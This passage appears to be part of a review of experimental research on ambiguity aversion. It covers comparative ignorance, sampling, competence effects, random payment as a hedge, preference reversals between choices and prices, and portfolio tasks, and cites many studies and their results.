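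The harder disagreement is about what counts as a comparison. Fox and Tversky say that some people who see only the unknown urn will think of a 50–50 urn themselves, especially if they have met the problem before. On that view, aversion in a group that saw only one urn doesn't count against the comparative ignorance hypothesis, because its members may have made the comparison mentally. Arlo-Costa and Helzner reasonably doubt that this can be assumed whenever the data require it. Almost any result from separate pricing is compatible with a hypothesis that allows for unobserved comparisons. Experiments can still test the weaker claim that presenting the bets together widens the gap between their prices. Chow and Sarin's experiments support that claim, and *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments*, a study of experimental asset markets, also reports support for comparative ignorance.

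Most subjects in Santa Barbara and Munich were ambiguity-neutral even though they always saw the known and unknown odds together, the setting that should produce the most aversion. Separate evaluation would probably have brought the subjects even closer to neutrality.

Fox and Tversky's hypothesis also applies to comparisons with better-informed people. Chen's experiments with symbol coins removed that comparison, and most participants chose the ambiguous bets.

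### Drawing samples

In *Sampling experience reverses preferences for ambiguity* (2014), Ert and Trautmann let people draw sample outcomes from an ambiguous option before choosing. Their subjects showed the usual preference for known probabilities without sampling, but preferred the ambiguous option after sampling. A subject who draws six winning balls out of eight has good reason to prefer that urn to an even chance, but Ert and Trautmann found that such changes in belief explained only part of the reversal. They concluded that sampling also affects attitudes to ambiguity.

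Klingebiel and Zhu (2023) designed a cleaner separation, using real urns and varying the amount of evidence. They tested 98 students at a European business school individually. Each student faced 11 covered urns of 100 red and black balls, whose contents research assistants had set by rolling a twelve-sided die. For one urn, the student knew nothing else. For the other ten, the student saw the results of between 1 and 12 draws, with each ball put back before the next. The student then chose between the covered urn and open urns holding 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 100 balls of the winning colour, first with red as the winning colour and then with black, with €20 at stake.

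Klingebiel and Zhu measured how ambiguous an urn was by the variance of its chance of red. Suppose a student starts out thinking every chance of red equally likely and then sees y red balls in n draws. The chance that the next ball is red becomes

q = (y + 1) / (n + 2),

and the variance is

q(1 − q) / (n + 3).

With no draws the variance is 0.083. After two red balls in eight draws, q is 0.30 and the variance falls to 0.019.

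Each student bet on both colours, so the sum of their two matching probabilities shows their attitude to ambiguity, whatever the sample led them to believe.

Aversion grew with ambiguity and was largest for the urn without a sample. In lines fitted to each student's answers, aversion rose with ambiguity for 73 of the 98 students and fell for 23. For 40 students, the line went from ambiguity seeking at low ambiguity to aversion at high ambiguity. Students whose lines crossed zero did so at an average variance of 0.018, which is the variance left after about eleven draws if the sample is evenly mixed.

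The slope is well supported, since random answers would have produced about as many rising lines as falling ones. The points where the lines cross zero are much less certain. The number of winning balls in the open urns changed in steps of ten, so a neutral student who thinks red and black equally likely could face a tie when the open urn holds 50 winning balls. If that student takes the covered urn, the matching probability is 0.55 for both colours and the student looks ambiguity-seeking by ten points. A student who breaks the tie the other way looks equally averse. The assistants also started every list with the open urn that had no winning balls, so students who tend to switch late would look ambiguity-seeking on every list. Some of the crossings are also extrapolations, since the lowest was at a variance of 0.00008 and even twelve red balls in twelve draws leave a variance of 0.004.

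More information doesn't always reduce aversion. In *Learning under ambiguity*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) had 64 finance students in Rotterdam trade options on newly listed shares, which had little price history. As the students learned more about a share's returns, they became more sensitive to likelihood, but their pessimism, which corresponds to ambiguity aversion, did not change. One possible reason for the difference from urn experiments is that repeated draws steadily reveal an urn's contents, whereas a few weeks of prices still leave a share's next move very uncertain.

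A source of uncertainty can therefore affect choices in two ways. People may simply like one source better than another, which economists call source preference, or they may distinguish likelihoods less finely in one than in the other. Lotito, Maffioletti and Santoni examine both in *Testing source influence on ambiguity reaction* (2024). The two are easy to confuse. Take a person with no general aversion (b = 0) whose insensitivity a is 0.2 for domestic shares and 0.5 for foreign ones. Their matching probability for an event they consider p likely is a/2 + (1 − a)p:

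| Event's likelihood, in the person's view | Domestic shares | Foreign shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

An experimenter who offered only likely gains would wrongly conclude that this person prefers domestic shares, and one who offered only unlikely gains would wrongly conclude the reverse. To find a true source preference, the experimenter has to offer bets on both an event and its opposite, and see whether the person favours the same source both times.

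### Which of these are ambiguity seeking?

The same check gives the competence experiments less support than their reputation suggests. On half of the quiz questions, Heath and Tversky offered the students a bet against their own answer. A student who was 75% confident could bet on being wrong or on drawing one of 25 winning chips from 100. Students who like betting on topics they know should like this bet too, since it concerns the same topic and is just as vague. The students chose it only 40.5% of the time, and their confidence made no systematic difference.

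A student who says 75% but would act on 85% prefers a bet on the answer to a draw with 75 winning chips in 100, and prefers a draw with 25 winning chips to a bet against the answer, which the student treats as having a 15% chance. Both choices are what subjective expected utility requires. The quiz results at high confidence could therefore come from students understating how sure they felt, without any liking for ambiguity. At low confidence, students avoided bets both for and against their answers, which does look like real aversion to ambiguity.

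Heath and Tversky replied to this objection that their participants were already overconfident, and more so on their strong subjects. But overconfidence is the gap between the probabilities people state and what happens, so it doesn't show whether they bet according to those probabilities. The scoring rule they used with the 23 experts is a better answer because it penalized misstatement. The experts' preference for their strong subject is the best evidence in these experiments that people seek ambiguity where they feel competent.

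Their last experiment did not rely on stated probabilities. Sixty-eight students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true, with different students pricing the statement and its opposite. Some statements were about familiar matters, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and others about unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. The familiar bets averaged $7.12 and the unfamiliar ones $5.96. Because these averages include both sides of each question, the gap reflects preference rather than belief. The students priced a coin toss for $15 at $7, which is 12 cents less than the familiar bets and $1.04 more than the unfamiliar ones. Most of the competence effect here is therefore ambiguity aversion that disappears when people know the topic, and very little of it is ambiguity seeking.

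For a few items, the median prices of a bet and its opposite added up to more than the two bets would pay. The median price was $7.50 for a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates live on campus and $10 for the opposite bet, a total of $17.50 for two bets that together pay $15.

Beliefs about probability help explain the liking for vague bets on unlikely events. In many of the older experiments on this point, the researchers gave subjects an estimate and told them how far to trust it. When Heath and Tversky's instructions said that subjects felt considerable uncertainty about a stated 0.01 chance of a loss, most subjects took the chance to be higher. When the instructions said that they felt confident in the figure, only 45% expected a revised estimate to be higher. For subjects who take the chance to be higher than stated, avoiding a vague 1% loss means avoiding a loss that seems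 more likely. For a stated chance of 0.90, the low-confidence instructions led 58% to expect a lower figure.

Beliefs about likelihood can also affect choices between urns. In an unpublished study that Heath and Tversky describe, Parayre and Kahneman compared a box with exactly 5% winning balls with one holding anywhere from 0 to 10%. Subjects rated likelihood by the length of a line, and 47% rated the vague box as likelier to win, 28% the clear one, and the rest saw no difference. Other subjects chose between very similar boxes for a $100 prize, and 74% took the vague one. If the two groups judged likelihood alike, belief explains most of those choices but not all. The other vague choices, made by about a quarter of the subjects, must have come mainly from people who saw the boxes as equally likely to win and were therefore ambiguity seeking in the strict sense. Nearly everyone who saw the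 boxes as equal must have chosen the vague one.

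## Random payment as a hedge against ambiguity

To separate what people believe from how they feel about ambiguity, an experimenter has to offer bets on both an event and its opposite. Most experimenters also pay for only one choice, drawn at random. Both practices are sensible, but together they let subjects remove the ambiguity, and an ambiguity-averse subject who does so will look neutral. Experimenters may therefore have counted some ambiguity-averse people as neutral.

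### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a person who lets a fair coin choose between red and black has an even chance of winning, whatever the mix in the urn. The coin toss also protects a suspicious subject. Raiffa used this argument to defend Savage: if anyone can turn the unknown urn into a 50% chance by tossing a coin, it makes no sense to pay more for an urn with exactly 50 reds. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, writes that Savage apparently supported the rebuttal. But even in private letters, Savage never denied that he had knowingly broken his own axioms when faced with Ellsberg's urns.

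Suppose the experimenter has already drawn a ball and is hiding it when the coin is tossed. The person will bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the hidden ball is red, they win on heads, and if it is black, they win on tails. Either way, their chance of winning is 50%.

If the coin comes first, the argument is less convincing, because a person who has tossed heads is left with an ambiguous bet on red. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will then want to toss again or go back to the known urn. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) lists this inability to commit as one of four reasons why an ambiguity-averse person might not follow Raiffa's advice. The other three are that the person may not think of randomising, may not work through the reasoning, or may have no coin and no way to imitate one. An experimenter who pays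 for one random choice removes two of these obstacles, because the payment draw works as a coin and the subject can't repeat it.

### One payment for two choices

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, built their experiment on the simplest case. A known bag holds one red and one blue chip. An unknown bag holds two chips, each of which could be red or blue. The subject picks a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a fair draw then decides which of the two bets counts. The chance of winning depends on which chip comes out of the unknown bag:

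| Bag for the red bet | Bag for the blue bet | Chance of winning if the unknown bag yields red | Chance of winning if it yields blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 50% | 50% |
| Unknown | Unknown | 50% | 50% |
| Unknown | Known | 75% | 25% |
| Known | Unknown | 25% | 75% |

A subject who takes the unknown bag both times wins on a red chip if the red bet counts and on a blue chip if the blue bet counts. Each bet has a 50% chance of counting, so the subject has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of chips in the bag. An ambiguity-averse person who sees this has no reason to prefer the known bag, and should choose the unknown bag both times if it pays even slightly more.

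Matching probabilities have the same problem. Suppose a subject fills in one choice list for red and an identical one for black, and one randomly chosen row from the two lists determines the payment. If the subject takes the unknown urn in the same rows of both lists, they have an overall 50% chance of winning whenever one of those rows is chosen. They should therefore take the unknown urn where the known chance is below 50% and refuse it where the known chance is above 50%. Both matching probabilities are then 0.50 and sum to 1, as they would for an ambiguity-neutral subject.

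Sophie Bade, Christoph Kuzmics, Jörg Oechssler with Alex Roomets, Yaron Azrieli with Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy, and Baillon's group all reached this conclusion in papers first circulated between 2011 and 2014. Kuzmics's result is the most general. It covers models of ambiguity aversion in which nobody picks an option that is worse than another however the facts turn out. In these models, a person who can randomise and commit to the outcome never makes a choice that subjective expected utility rules out.

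### Isolation and integration

Whether the payment draw hides ambiguity aversion depends on whether subjects isolate or integrate their choices. Subjects who isolate treat each choice as if it were the only one, so their choices reveal their attitude under any of these payment rules. If they are averse to ambiguity, they take the known bag when betting on red and again when betting on blue. Subjects who integrate treat all the choices and the payment draw as one large gamble, and can see that the ambiguous bets offset each other.

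For an integrating subject, the timing of the payment draw may matter too. The experimenter can make the draw before anyone chooses and seal the result in an envelope. The subject might then reason that they dislike the unknown bag whether the envelope contains the red bet or the blue bet, so they should avoid it both times. Azrieli and his co-authors call the condition behind this reasoning statewise monotonicity. It requires that a person who prefers bet A to bet B, and bet C to bet D, also prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or D. Another subject may not care whether the payment draw comes before or after the chip is drawn, a condition called reversal of order. This subject treats the sealed envelope like a coin tossed at the end, and the hedge works.

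| How an ambiguity-averse subject sees the experiment | One choice only | Payment draw after the chip | Payment draw before the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | aversion shows | aversion shows | aversion shows |
| Integration with statewise monotonicity | aversion shows | hidden | aversion shows |
| Integration with reversal of order | aversion shows | hidden | hidden |

An ambiguity-averse subject who integrates their choices can't satisfy both statewise monotonicity and reversal of order. Suppose they prefer a known bet for €10 to an unknown bet for €10.20, whether the bet is on red or on blue. By statewise monotonicity, they prefer an even chance of the two known bets to an even chance of the two unknown ones. By reversal of order, they are indifferent to whether the payment draw comes first or last. When it comes last, the known bets give a 50% chance of €10 and the unknown bets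 a 50% chance of €10.20, so the subject would be preferring the smaller prize at the same odds.

### Five groups and a 20-cent premium

In the main experiment, 434 subjects chose between winning €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one. The extra 20 cents gave indifferent subjects a reason to choose the unknown bag, so anyone who took the known bag gave up a larger prize to avoid ambiguity. A subject who cares only about average winnings is almost indifferent between a 50% chance of €10 and a 49% chance of €10.20, so ambiguity aversion equivalent to little more than a one-point drop in the percentage chance of winning was enough to make the known bag the better choice.

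The 84 subjects in the control group picked a colour, made a single choice of bag, and knew that this choice would count. The other four groups, of 87 to 89 subjects each, were paid for one randomly selected choice. Two groups chose a bag for red and a bag for blue. The other two made six choices, three per colour, with the 20-cent premium on the unknown bag, on neither or on the known bag. In one group of each pair, subjects drew sealed envelopes containing the paid choice before making any choices. In the other, a die roll selected the paid choice after the chips had been drawn.

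In the control group, 50% took the known bag. Among the subjects with two choices, 28.7% took it both times when the payment draw came first and 25.3% when it came last. Both figures are significantly lower than the control's but not significantly different from each other. The figures for the groups with six choices were also between 25% and 29%, so the extra choices didn't change the effect.

Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the averse subjects considered each choice in isolation, while the other half integrated their choices and hedged. Since the timing of the draw made no difference, they think the integrating subjects satisfied reversal of order. They had expected the sealed envelopes to bring the aversion back. Other researchers also draw the paid question before the choices begin, as von Gaudecker and his co-authors did with their Dutch panel, but this precaution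 did not restore the aversion in Baillon and colleagues' experiment.

### Did the subjects really hedge?

Guessing would produce the same headline numbers. A subject who picks bags at random takes the known one 50% of the time in a single choice, and takes it twice 25% of the time. The working-paper version, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, gives the counts that rule out guessing as the whole explanation:

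| Bag for red, bag for blue | Payment draw first | Payment draw last |
|---|---|---|
| Known, known | 25 | 22 |
| Known, unknown | 16 | 24 |
| Unknown, known | 9 | 6 |
| Unknown, unknown | 37 | 35 |

Guessers would have spread evenly over the four rows, but choosing the unknown bag twice was by far the most common answer. In the groups with six choices, guessing would have made three quarters of subjects contradict themselves, for example by taking the unknown bag without a premium but refusing it with one, and far fewer did. Most subjects in these groups who weren't strictly averse were neutral, or so weakly averse that 20 cents was enough to change their choice. Few were ambiguity-seeking, which fits the theory, since the hedge should make averse people look neutral, not ambiguity-seeking.

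The subjects who chose one bag of each kind, about a third of the two groups with two choices, are a bigger problem for the estimate that half of the averse subjects hedged. A neutral person who thinks blue is more likely than red in the unknown bag would choose this way, and in the control group should pick blue and take the unknown bag. But if these people didn't think ahead when they picked a colour, about half of them would have ended up with the colour for which they preferred the known bag, and would have counted as averse. Adding half of the 55 mixed choosers to the 47 who took the known bag twice gives 43% of the 174 subjects. The difference between that and the control group's 50% could easily be due to chance.

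The control subjects' colour choices suggest that many thought ahead. Of the 42 who took the unknown bag, 32 had picked blue, and most of the mixed choosers in the other groups also preferred the unknown bag for blue. But a simple liking for blue would produce the same pattern. Random payment almost certainly lowered the measured rate of aversion, but the share of averse people who hedged could be well below half.

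### Filling the bag after the draw

Models by Kota Saito (2015) and by Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang (2020) led the three researchers to a second experiment. In these models an ambiguity-averse person behaves as if an opponent will fill the unknown bag in the worst possible way. If the opponent fills the bag before the payment draw, they can't know which colour will count, so betting on both colours is a perfect hedge. If they fill it afterwards, they can put in two blue chips when the red bet counts, and the hedge fails.

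The new experiment had 215 subjects in four groups. Two groups made a single choice, and the experimenter filled the unknown bag before the choice in one group and after it in the other. The other two groups made choices for both colours under random payment. For both of these groups the experimenter filled the bag after the payment draw, so according to this theory they had no hedge.

Filling the bag later did not increase aversion in the groups with a single choice. This suggests that subjects weren't hedging by tossing an imaginary coin to pick a colour, as in Raiffa's argument, because they should lose that protection when the bag is filled afterwards. Under random payment, strict aversion was 11 percentage points less common than in the single-choice groups, a difference significant only at the 10% level. From this difference and the single-choice baseline of 42.5%, the researchers estimate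 that about a quarter of the averse subjects still hedged. The pandemic had cut the experiment short, well below the planned 80 subjects per group, and none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. The follow-up therefore weakly supports the main finding and suggests a smaller effect.

### What this means for the neutral majorities

Random payment creates a full hedge only if the subject can bet on both sides of the same unknown mix. Many of the experiments that found most subjects to be ambiguity-neutral don't meet this condition.

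Charness and his co-authors paid students for one of the six envelopes, chosen by a die. Students could bet on green in one envelope and blue in another, but each envelope had its own unknown mix, so the bets offset each other only if the mixes were similar. If random payment still hid half of the averse students, as in the experiment with two bags, the true averse share would be about 16% instead of 8%. Even if all the hidden students had counted as neutral, the neutral share would fall only from 60% to 52%. In the first round of the later experiment with a fixed colour, blue was the only ambiguous bet, so a draw among the three rows couldn't offset it, and half of those students were still neutral.

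Binmore and colleagues also paid at random, for two of 24 choices, and their subjects bet on both black and white. But a third version of the experiment, which removed the simplest hedge, produced the same answers as the second. In Kocher and his co-authors' experiment, subjects bet on their own colour throughout, so they had no opposite bet that could cancel the ambiguity, whichever choice counted. Hedging of this kind can't account for neutral shares of 63% to 82%.

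Designs that measure matching probabilities for an event and its opposite are more exposed to hedging if they pay for one answer drawn at random. The indexes a and b rely on such designs, since they use single events and the pairs of events that make up their opposites. Hedging pulls b towards zero, so an average b of 0.10 in a group could come from stronger aversion in only some of its members. The experimenter can avoid the problem by asking for one choice and letting the subject pick the colour, but that design can identify only aversion, since a bet on the unknown bag may just reflect a belief about the mix. Baillon and his co-authors see no way to avoid this limitation. To measure the full range of attitudes, an experimenter must assume either that subjects isolate their choices or that they think the colours equally likely.

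Inconsistent answers are also harder to interpret if people hedge. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that in experiments such as Binmore's and Stahl's, relatively few subjects choose consistently, and those who do tend to be neutral. These results are weaker evidence that ambiguity aversion is mostly noise than they appear, because an averse subject may mix bets on purpose to avoid depending on one unknown colour, and the experimenter will then record the subject as inconsistent.

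Hedging also can't explain why half of the control group took the unknown bag. They made one choice for real money, with no second bet to offset it, and they could have avoided the ambiguity for 20 cents. Some may have been seeking ambiguity, some may have strongly believed that one colour was more likely, and some may have been averse, but not enough to give up 20 cents. The rest were neutral. Removing random payment therefore makes aversion more common, but it doesn't produce the large majority of averse subjects that Ellsberg's example might suggest.

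### Offering the coin and explaining it

If subjects hedge through a payment rule that nobody has pointed out to them, they should readily use a hedge that the experimenter offers openly. Kuzmics and his co-authors tested this at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 364 students who each made one choice for $10. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and students could bet on white but not on red. The other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. A student who maximises subjective expected utility never bets on white, because they must give at least one of green and yellow a chance of 50% or more.

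Some students could also choose a fourth option, in which another participant drew the balls and then tossed a coin to decide whether the bet was on green or yellow. This option has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix, against 49% for white, so nobody who follows the usual models of ambiguity aversion should choose white when the coin toss is available.

Before choosing, some groups also watched short videos. One explained that betting by coin flip wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. Another presented the opposite view, that once the coin has landed, the student holds a bet whose chance of winning is unknown. Students without the coin option saw versions about an imaginary coin.

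| Videos | Bet on white, no coin on offer | Bet on white, coin on offer | Took the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| For the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Against the coin | – | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without a video, only about a quarter of the students used the coin, and the small drop in bets on white could easily be due to chance. Two thirds used it after watching the video explaining the case for it, and more than half did after watching both videos.

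Kuzmics and colleagues draw two conclusions. First, the students who changed their choices can't have fully understood the bets initially, since the videos contained no new facts about the prizes or the odds. Second, students seem to have found models of ambiguity aversion reasonable on reflection, since with both videos they moved towards white when those models allow that bet and away from it when they don't. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Among students without the coin option, choices did not differ significantly between those who watched both videos and those who watched none. After both videos, white was more common without the coin than with it (58% against 23%), but the researchers thought of that comparison only after seeing the data. Students without the coin were also more likely to report that the videos had made their preferences less clear (17% against 3%).

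The three researchers use the two groups that saw both videos to divide the population roughly into three types. At least 23% chose white over a better bet, which no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows. Up to 35% made choices that fit ambiguity aversion but not subjective expected utility, and the remaining 42% or so made choices that fit subjective expected utility.

*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports a companion experiment that gave 27 students at Washington University in St. Louis a hedge without mentioning a coin. The boxes were the same, but two sample draws from the unknown box came before the bet, and the students decided in advance how to bet after each possible result. Green followed by yellow is as likely as yellow followed by green, whatever the mix, so the order of two different colours works as a fair coin. A student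 who bets on green after one order and on yellow after the other wins half the time in those cases, which again beats white. Yet 17 of the 27 planned to bet on white after both orders. Fifteen of those 17 said they would also have chosen white without samples, which suggests that they were making Ellsberg's usual choice and had missed the hedge.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that half of all averse subjects hedge through random payment. In a 2011 experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler, only 6 of 35 averse subjects liked randomising. Baillon and his co-authors, however, printed the red and blue bets together on one sheet and made the order of events as plain as they could. A more ordinary experiment, with dozens of choices spread over many screens, may well give people less chance to notice a hedge. But if few students randomise even when the experimenter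 offers them a coin, careless colour picking by the mixed choosers seems to explain more of the drop from 50% to 27% than hedging does.

### Paying one subject in ten

Some experimenters save money by paying only a few subjects. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2024), in *Pay all subjects or pay only some?*, tested this on 182 students in Lille. Half knew that they would be paid for one of their choices. The others each drew a sealed envelope at the start, and only the one in ten whose envelope contained a happy face were paid for a choice. Everyone chose between €20 bets and a list of sure amounts, and picked which colour to bet on for each urn.

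| | Everyone paid | One in ten paid |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the known urn | €8.48 | €8.85 |
| Average value of the unknown urn | €7.19 | €7.82 |
| Averse | 52.3% | 55.8% |
| Neutral | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| Seeking | 13.6% | 12.8% |

None of the differences between the groups is significant. With 91 students in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the estimated difference for the unknown urn was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Paying one student in ten therefore didn't change attitudes to ambiguity by much, though a small effect remains possible. In theory it shouldn't create a hedge, because the draw that decides who gets paid is independent of the colour of the ball.

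These students faced random payment over more than a hundred choices, yet slightly more than half were ambiguity-averse, about the same as in the control group that made one choice. They named only one colour for each ambiguous urn, so the payment draw couldn't cancel the ambiguity within an urn. This supports the view that the hedge comes from bets on opposite colours and not from random payment in general.

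Evidence on whether paying only some subjects changes attitudes to risk is mixed. Aydogan and colleagues list four earlier studies that found no difference between paying everyone and paying only some subjects, two that found more risk aversion when everyone was paid, and one that found less. Freeborn, McAlvanah and Anderson, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that subjects were less risk-averse when only some of them would be paid. These subjects were still more risk-averse than those who were certain of payment but played for stakes cut to the same expected value, so they seemed to discount the prizes only partly for the chance of not being paid.

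Using real rather than hypothetical stakes seems to change the size of effects more than their direction. Fox and Tversky's comparison effect also appeared with real money, and in Heath and Tversky's quiz the effect of confidence was about half as large among paid students as among unpaid ones. Binmore's online subjects played for almost no money, and their results differed from the laboratory results mainly in being noisier.

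## Choices, prices and portfolios give different answers

Even when an experimenter has dealt with suspicion and hedging, similar people can give different answers depending on the form of the question. *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2011) reports five experiments, with 364 subjects in all, that differed mainly in one question.

Each subject saw a known urn with 20 red and 20 black balls and an unknown urn with 40 balls in an unknown mix. They picked a winning colour and chose which urn to bet on, for a prize of €50 (€15 in one experiment). On the same sheet, they valued each bet. In three experiments they stated the highest price they would pay, in one they stated the lowest price at which they would sell, and in one they completed lists of choices between the bet and sure amounts of money.

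### Indifferent subjects in a forced choice

Across the five experiments, 257 subjects (71%) bet on the known urn and 107 (29%) on the unknown one. The sheet had no box for indifference, so every subject counts as either ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking.

Of the 364 subjects, 123 gave both bets the same value. Of these, 69 chose the known urn and 54 the unknown one, a split that could easily be chance. They made up half of all the subjects who chose the unknown urn and about a quarter of those who chose the known one. Forced choices therefore overstate both ambiguity seeking and ambiguity aversion, but they overstate seeking proportionally more.

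### Choosing one urn and paying more for the other

In the first experiment, 59 econometrics students in Rotterdam stated the most they would pay for each bet, without having to pay it. Those who had chosen the known urn offered €11.64 for it on average and €6.27 for the unknown one. The 22 who had chosen the unknown urn also offered more for the known one, contrary to their choice, at €12.25 compared with €9.50.

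In the second experiment, the experimenters gave four randomly selected subjects €30 each and used a die to determine whether each subject would play their chosen bet or be offered one of the bets for sale. For a sale, they drew a random price between €0 and €50, and the subject bought the bet at that price if it was below their stated maximum. Subjects gained nothing by misstating their maximum, since it affected only whether they bought the bet, not the price they paid. In the third experiment, every subject played their chosen bet for real, with a smaller prize of €15.

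| Experiment | Chose the unknown urn | Of these, priced the known urn higher | Priced both the same | Priced the unknown urn higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical prices | 22 of 59 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Prices that could count | 15 of 74 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Every choice played, €15 prize | 17 of 63 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

Altogether, 26 of the 54 people who chose the unknown urn put a higher price on the known one, but only 1 of the 142 who chose the known urn put a higher price on the unknown one. If carelessness had caused these mismatches, there should have been many more of the second kind.

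Another possibility is that nearly everyone is ambiguity-averse and some people make mistakes when they choose. To check, Trautmann and colleagues interviewed the nine inconsistent subjects from the third experiment and pointed out the mismatch, but none wanted to change a choice. This is weak evidence, because people tend to defend what they have just done. The experiment with lists is a better test.

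### Loss aversion in the price of a bet

The interviews suggested how the mismatch arises. Subjects began with the known urn, because an even chance of €50 is easier to price, and then marked the unknown urn down from there. Trautmann and colleagues infer that the known bet became the reference point, the outcome against which people count gains and losses. There are four cases:

| Known urn | Unknown urn | Unknown bet compared with the known one |
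|---|---|---|
| wins | wins | no difference |
| wins | loses | €50 worse |
| loses | wins | €50 better |
| loses | loses | no difference |

The cases where the urns differ are equally likely and equally ambiguous, so a person's attitude to ambiguity gives them no reason to weigh one more than the other. Loss aversion does give them a reason, because it is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

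A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take someone who is neutral towards ambiguity, thinks the four cases equally likely and counts each lost euro as 1.5 gained ones. Let d be the discount they want on the unknown bet. When the urns agree, they are better off by d. When only the unknown urn wins, they are better off by 50 + d, and when only the known urn wins, they are worse off by 50 − d. They are indifferent when

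2d + (50 + d) = 1.5 × (50 − d),

which gives d = €5.56. In the first experiment, the subjects who chose the known urn had an average discount of €5.37. Modest loss aversion could therefore produce a gap of that size in someone with no dislike of ambiguity at all. In a direct choice, the reference point is probably the subject's existing wealth, so neither bet can bring a loss.

If this account is right, the mismatch should shrink when subjects have less reason to judge one bet against the other. In the fourth experiment, 79 subjects chose between each bet and nine sure amounts. Of the 26 who had chosen the unknown urn, only 2 valued the known urn more highly and 8 the unknown one, so their choices apparently reflected real preferences. In the last experiment, subjects stated selling prices, and some of those who had chosen the unknown bet may have used it as their reference point. Five of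 27 reversed, fewer than with buying prices, as the researchers had predicted.

The experiments varied the question, not loss aversion itself, so their results fit the explanation but do not prove it. A subject who just feels a vague bet should cost less would answer the same way.

### What this means for studies that use prices

Whatever the cause, the effect on measured aversion is large. The average gap between the two bets, across all subjects in each experiment, was 18%, 22% and 28% of the known bet's expected value when subjects stated buying prices, and 7% when they used lists. The groups were different people, but those who used lists had chosen the unknown urn about as often as the others, so a difference in taste is unlikely to explain much of the difference in gaps.

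Buying prices also hide ambiguity seeking. Of the 196 subjects who stated them, 54 had chosen the unknown urn, but only 5 (3%) priced it higher. Trautmann and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Keren and Gerritsen that found a similar share, 2.6%. They recommend that researchers avoid buying prices or adjust them, particularly when results are meant to guide policy. The same problem could arise outside the laboratory, when people value several investments side by side or say what they would pay to reduce an uncertain health risk.

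The finding also affects the comparative ignorance hypothesis. A person who prices the unknown bag alone has no known bag to use as a reference point, so loss aversion could explain some of the extra gap that Fox and Tversky found in joint pricing.

Selling prices can show ambiguity seeking or ambiguity aversion depending on which bet the experimenter picks. In *Preference Reversals Under Ambiguity*, Maafi (2011) offered subjects a bet with a high chance of a small prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. In such experiments people often choose the likelier bet but ask a higher price for the other. Maafi found that this happened more often when the probabilities were ambiguous, because subjects then asked more for the unlikely bet and less for the likely one. This pattern fits likelihood insensitivity.

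### The rows of a choice list

Lists avoid the comparison between the bets but can hide weak attitudes. The sure amounts in the fourth experiment were €1, €2, €3, €4, €5, €10, €15, €20 and €25, so a subject who thinks one bet is worth €11 and the other €14 switches at the same row for both and looks neutral. In the first experiment, people who chose the unknown urn priced it €2.75 lower than the known urn on average, and a gap of that size would fall within a single €5 step about 45% of the time. Some of the drop in reversals is therefore rounding. But rounding can't explain why people who chose the unknown urn valued it €0.86 more than the known urn on average in the lists, instead of less.

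People who are unsure of their answer may also drift towards the middle of a list, perhaps assuming that the experimenter put the sensible answers there. If they do this for both bets, the two values converge and aversion disappears. In a list of known chances, the effect depends on where the neutral row sits. The middle rows in Kocher and colleagues' lists were 45% for the even bets and 13% for the unlikely ones. Their non-neutral subjects typically switched next to those rows, at 43% and 15%, so a pull to the middle could have produced the same matching probabilities as the fourfold pattern. However, the subjects' direct choices also leaned towards that pattern.

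The €50 lists help show how strongly the middle row can influence subjects' answers. The middle row was €5, and five of the nine rows offered €5 or less. Yet only 1 of the 79 subjects valued the known bet at €5 or less, and only 5 valued the unknown bet that low. Subjects evidently don't choose the middle row when they find its value absurd. A drift of a euro or two would not show up here, but it would be enough to turn a weakly averse subject into a neutral one.

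### Spreading money over three accounts

In portfolio tasks, subjects divide a budget among bets instead of pricing a bet or choosing between two. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at prices that changed from round to round. The computer then picked one of the accounts. One account had a known 1/3 chance of being picked, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to 2/3. Only one round counted for payment, and subjects received 50 cents for each token they held in the account picked in that round.

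Putting equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts removes the ambiguity, so the clearest sign of aversion is matching those two accounts more often than other pairs. After the researchers excluded portfolios that were equal across all three accounts or left an account nearly empty, subjects split the ambiguous pair almost evenly (between 45:55 and 55:45) in 32.4% of portfolios, compared with 26.4% and 28.2% for the two pairs that included the known account. Overall, subjects leaned only slightly towards aversion.

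Some subjects' choices also reveal little about their attitude to ambiguity. One subject put almost the same number of tokens into every account in every round, which removes both risk and ambiguity. Another put nearly everything into the cheapest account, as someone who cared only about average winnings would. Portfolios of these two kinds made up 20.0% and 6.5% of the total, respectively. Subjects had not seen the later budgets when making each choice, so hedging through the payment draw would have been difficult.

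To measure attitudes, Ahn and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's 50 choices:

U = ⅔α·u(lower) + ⅓·u(known) + ⅔(1 − α)·u(higher).

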